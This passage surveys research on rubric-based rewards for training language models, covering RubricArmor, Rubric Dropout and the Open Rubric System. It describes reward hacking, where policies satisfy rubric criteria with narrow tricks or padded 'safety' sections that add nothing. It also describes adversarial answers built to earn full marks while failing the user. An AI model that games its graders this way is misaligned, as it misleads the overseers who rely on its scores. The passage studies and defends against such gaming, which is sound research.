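1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the user, and describes the fault.
2. The judge checks that the answer gets full marks.
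3. A quality judge, which does not see the rubric, checks that the fault is real and serious.
4. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this fault and similar ones.
5. The judge checks that the answer now loses points, and a reviewer checks that the repair has kept the other valid criteria.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. A response that places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric checks the location too.

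RubricArmor automates the half of Sadler's test that looks for work that does well on every criterion but isn't good. It doesn't look for outstanding answers that the rubric underrates, such as the one that includes a question about weak or numb legs.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which one response was known to be better. The repaired rubrics picked the better one 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent before repair and 74.0 percent for their own run of the *Chasing the Tail* method. Accuracy fell to 71.7 percent when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out a bad answer. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark), so the improvement came mainly from better criteria rather than more of them.

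Repairing the rubrics also improved the results of training, though the benefit was smaller. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with a style-corrected win rate of 53.5 percent on Arena-Hard. Training raised it to 54.1 percent with the original rubrics and 56.6 percent with the repaired ones.

The same model acts as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so an error it can't recognize, perhaps the twenty-minute claim, could go undetected in all four roles.

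### Grading on a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the rubric's wording fixed but removes a random share of the criteria at each training step, typically 30 to 50 percent, and calculates the reward from the rest. It keeps at least three criteria and uses the same ones for every response to a prompt so that the scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is removed.

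On average, dropout doesn't change which responses come out ahead. Suppose one response leads its group by 5 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of five criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both have an average lead of 2.5 points. What differs is how much the lead varies from step to step:

variance of the lead = f·(1 − f) × sum of squared leads on the separate criteria

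where f is the share dropped. The standard deviation is 2.5 points for the response that depends on one criterion and about 1.1 for the other. *Rubric Dropout* offers this as an intuition about why the method might discourage narrow tricks, not as an established explanation. The same noise affects an honest answer whose one advantage is the bleeding warning. A developer could exempt such criteria from dropout, but the experiments did not try this.

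Dropout can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. An answer that meets all the criteria in the ibuprofen rubric gets full marks on every subset of them, whether or not it includes the twenty-minute claim.

In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini judged the training responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, periodically graded answers to prompts from other datasets. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on science rubrics averaged 50.4 percent late in training without dropout and 57.4 percent with half the criteria dropped. On medical prompts, the average was 28.2 percent without dropout and 30.1 percent with half the criteria dropped, but dropping 60 percent did slightly worse than dropping none.

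Dropout mostly slowed the decline after each run's peak score. The peaks were much closer, at 67.5 and 69.8 percent in science and 31.2 and 31.5 percent in medicine. A developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout, but finding the peak requires regular grading by the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much per token.

Nearly all the results come from single runs. The exception is a 4-billion-parameter model trained twice on medical prompts with half the criteria dropped. The first run averaged 26.2 percent and the second 23.1 percent, compared with 23.2 percent without dropout, so the second run showed no benefit. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance than the 2-point gain in medicine.

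Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria all reward clear organization and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5 percent of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six reported comparisons. However, the 2.8-point difference comes from the setting where both methods were run repeatedly, and it compares only the later runs. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

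### Writing criteria for each pair of responses

The most flexible method has no fixed list for a prompt. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, fix only what they call a meta-rubric, a general text on how to write criteria, what to give priority and which failures to treat as unacceptable. For each pair of responses, a judge lists the important differences, writes weighted criteria about them and compares the responses on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). A formula outside the judge then averages the verdicts:

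score = sum of w·v / sum of w

where w is a criterion's weight and v is the verdict. Suppose one answer about ibuprofen is accurate and the other makes the twenty-minute claim. The judge might write criteria for accuracy (weight 5), advice to see a pharmacist (3) and brevity (1). If the accurate answer is much better on the first, equal on the second and slightly worse on the third, it scores (5·2 + 3·0 − 1·1)/9 = 1.

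In training, the system picks one response at random from each group and compares the others with it. For a group of 16, this takes 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Automatic checks, such as for word count, add or subtract points.

On RewardBench 2, a test of judges, the full system agreed with the preferred answer 90.7 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 88.9 percent when the judge saw both responses but did not list their differences first, and to 86.2 percent when it wrote the criteria from the prompt alone, which shows that reading the responses helped. Replacing the final meta-rubric with an earlier draft lowered accuracy even more, to 85.4 percent, so the general principles that people and models set beforehand matter at least as much.

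Jia and colleagues also trained one model with the Open Rubric System and another with a conventional reward model. The first averaged 71.3 over five benchmarks and the second averaged 68.4. More than two thirds of that difference came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model grades writing. Scores on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell by one point.

### Whether the new criteria are emergent

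Criteria that a model writes during training resemble emergent categories, because nobody wrote them before the responses existed. Rezaei and colleagues told o3-mini to draw every new criterion from one of the responses and not to introduce criteria from its own knowledge, which resembles Glaser's advice to researchers.

Kelle's reply to Glaser applies here too. Any two long answers differ in hundreds of ways, and a model needs some prior idea of quality to decide which differences matter. Some of those ideas came from the instructions. The researchers told o3-mini to watch for switches between languages that might confuse the judge, and one of the new criteria for a chemistry question required the answer to keep to a single language. That criterion may have fit the responses, but the researchers had thought of it before o3-mini read them. Other common themes among the new criteria were practicality,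 clear organization and evidence, which a language model could easily have proposed without reading any responses.

The Open Rubric System comes closest to what Kelle and Blumer recommended. Its meta-rubric works like a set of sensitizing concepts, which direct the judge's attention but leave the specific criteria to be decided case by case. People also have some influence over the meta-rubric, since an automated search for better principles kept those that agreed most often with human preferences on about 2,000 pairs, and experts reviewed the domain-specific principles.

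Comparing responses has another limit, because it reveals only what varies between them. The table shows what could happen with the twenty-minute claim, assuming the model that writes the criteria knows it is false:

| Method | Some current answers make the claim | All current answers make the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues, initial model | Can add a criterion | Can add one if the initial model doesn't make the claim |
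| Rezaei and colleagues, previous step | Can add a criterion | Unlikely to add one |
| *DR Tulu* | Can add a criterion | Can add one, but then discards it |
| Jia and colleagues | Can add a criterion | No difference to base one on |

Comparing the policy with its initial version seems safest because it can reveal a flaw that has spread to every current answer. But it would miss a false claim that the initial model also made. If the model that writes the criteria treats that claim as true, none of these methods is likely to catch it, except perhaps *DR Tulu* when its search finds a source that contradicts the claim.

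These methods find qualities that the rubric doesn't list, but only those that the model can recognize and that the available responses or sources reveal. To test this directly, pharmacists could read the same pairs of answers and check which of their own criteria the model missed.

### The costs of a moving target

When the criteria change at every step, the reward may rise only because the latest criteria are easier. GRPO can still compare responses within a step if they share the same criteria. *DR Tulu* found that runs with higher training rewards did not necessarily do better on the benchmarks.

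The Open Rubric System makes scores somewhat less comparable even within a training step. It scores each response on criteria written for that response's own comparison, so two responses to the same prompt may be rewarded for different qualities.

Developers can keep a fixed test alongside the changing reward. Rezaei and colleagues evaluated their policies on human-written rubrics that never included the new criteria. But a fixed rubric isn't enough if the judge is weak. In the medical runs of *Rubric Dropout*, the training judge gave scores of around 98 percent on the full training rubrics, with or without dropout, while a stronger judge's scores on other prompts were falling.

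Most of these methods also need more computation. For one of their datasets, Rezaei and colleagues trained on 1,500 prompts three times each. Each pass over a prompt requires eight comparisons and one merging call, which adds about 40,500 model calls in total, not counting the extra responses from the comparison model. The judge also has to check almost twice as many criteria as in the human-written rubrics, which averaged about ten. RubricArmor does its extra computation once per prompt, before training. Dropout needs no extra calls, because the judge still grades the full list and the formula leaves out part of it.

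The same run would have produced roughly 36,000 new criteria, more than twice the 15,528 that people had written for those prompts. Nobody is likely to read them all. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, a user asks how to make a compound from glyoxal, and one of the two sets of new criteria is about protecting human neurons. The mistake may be in the figure rather than the training run. A chemist reviewing the criteria would have caught it at once, but an error like the one about limewater would be harder to spot.

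A changing rubric may also allow a new kind of gaming, because the policy's responses now influence the criteria. Suppose one answer has a section headed "Key safety points" that only repeats the rest of the answer. If the model that writes the criteria wrongly treats this section as a strength, it may add a criterion that rewards such sections. Training will then make them more common, even though no person decided they should earn points.
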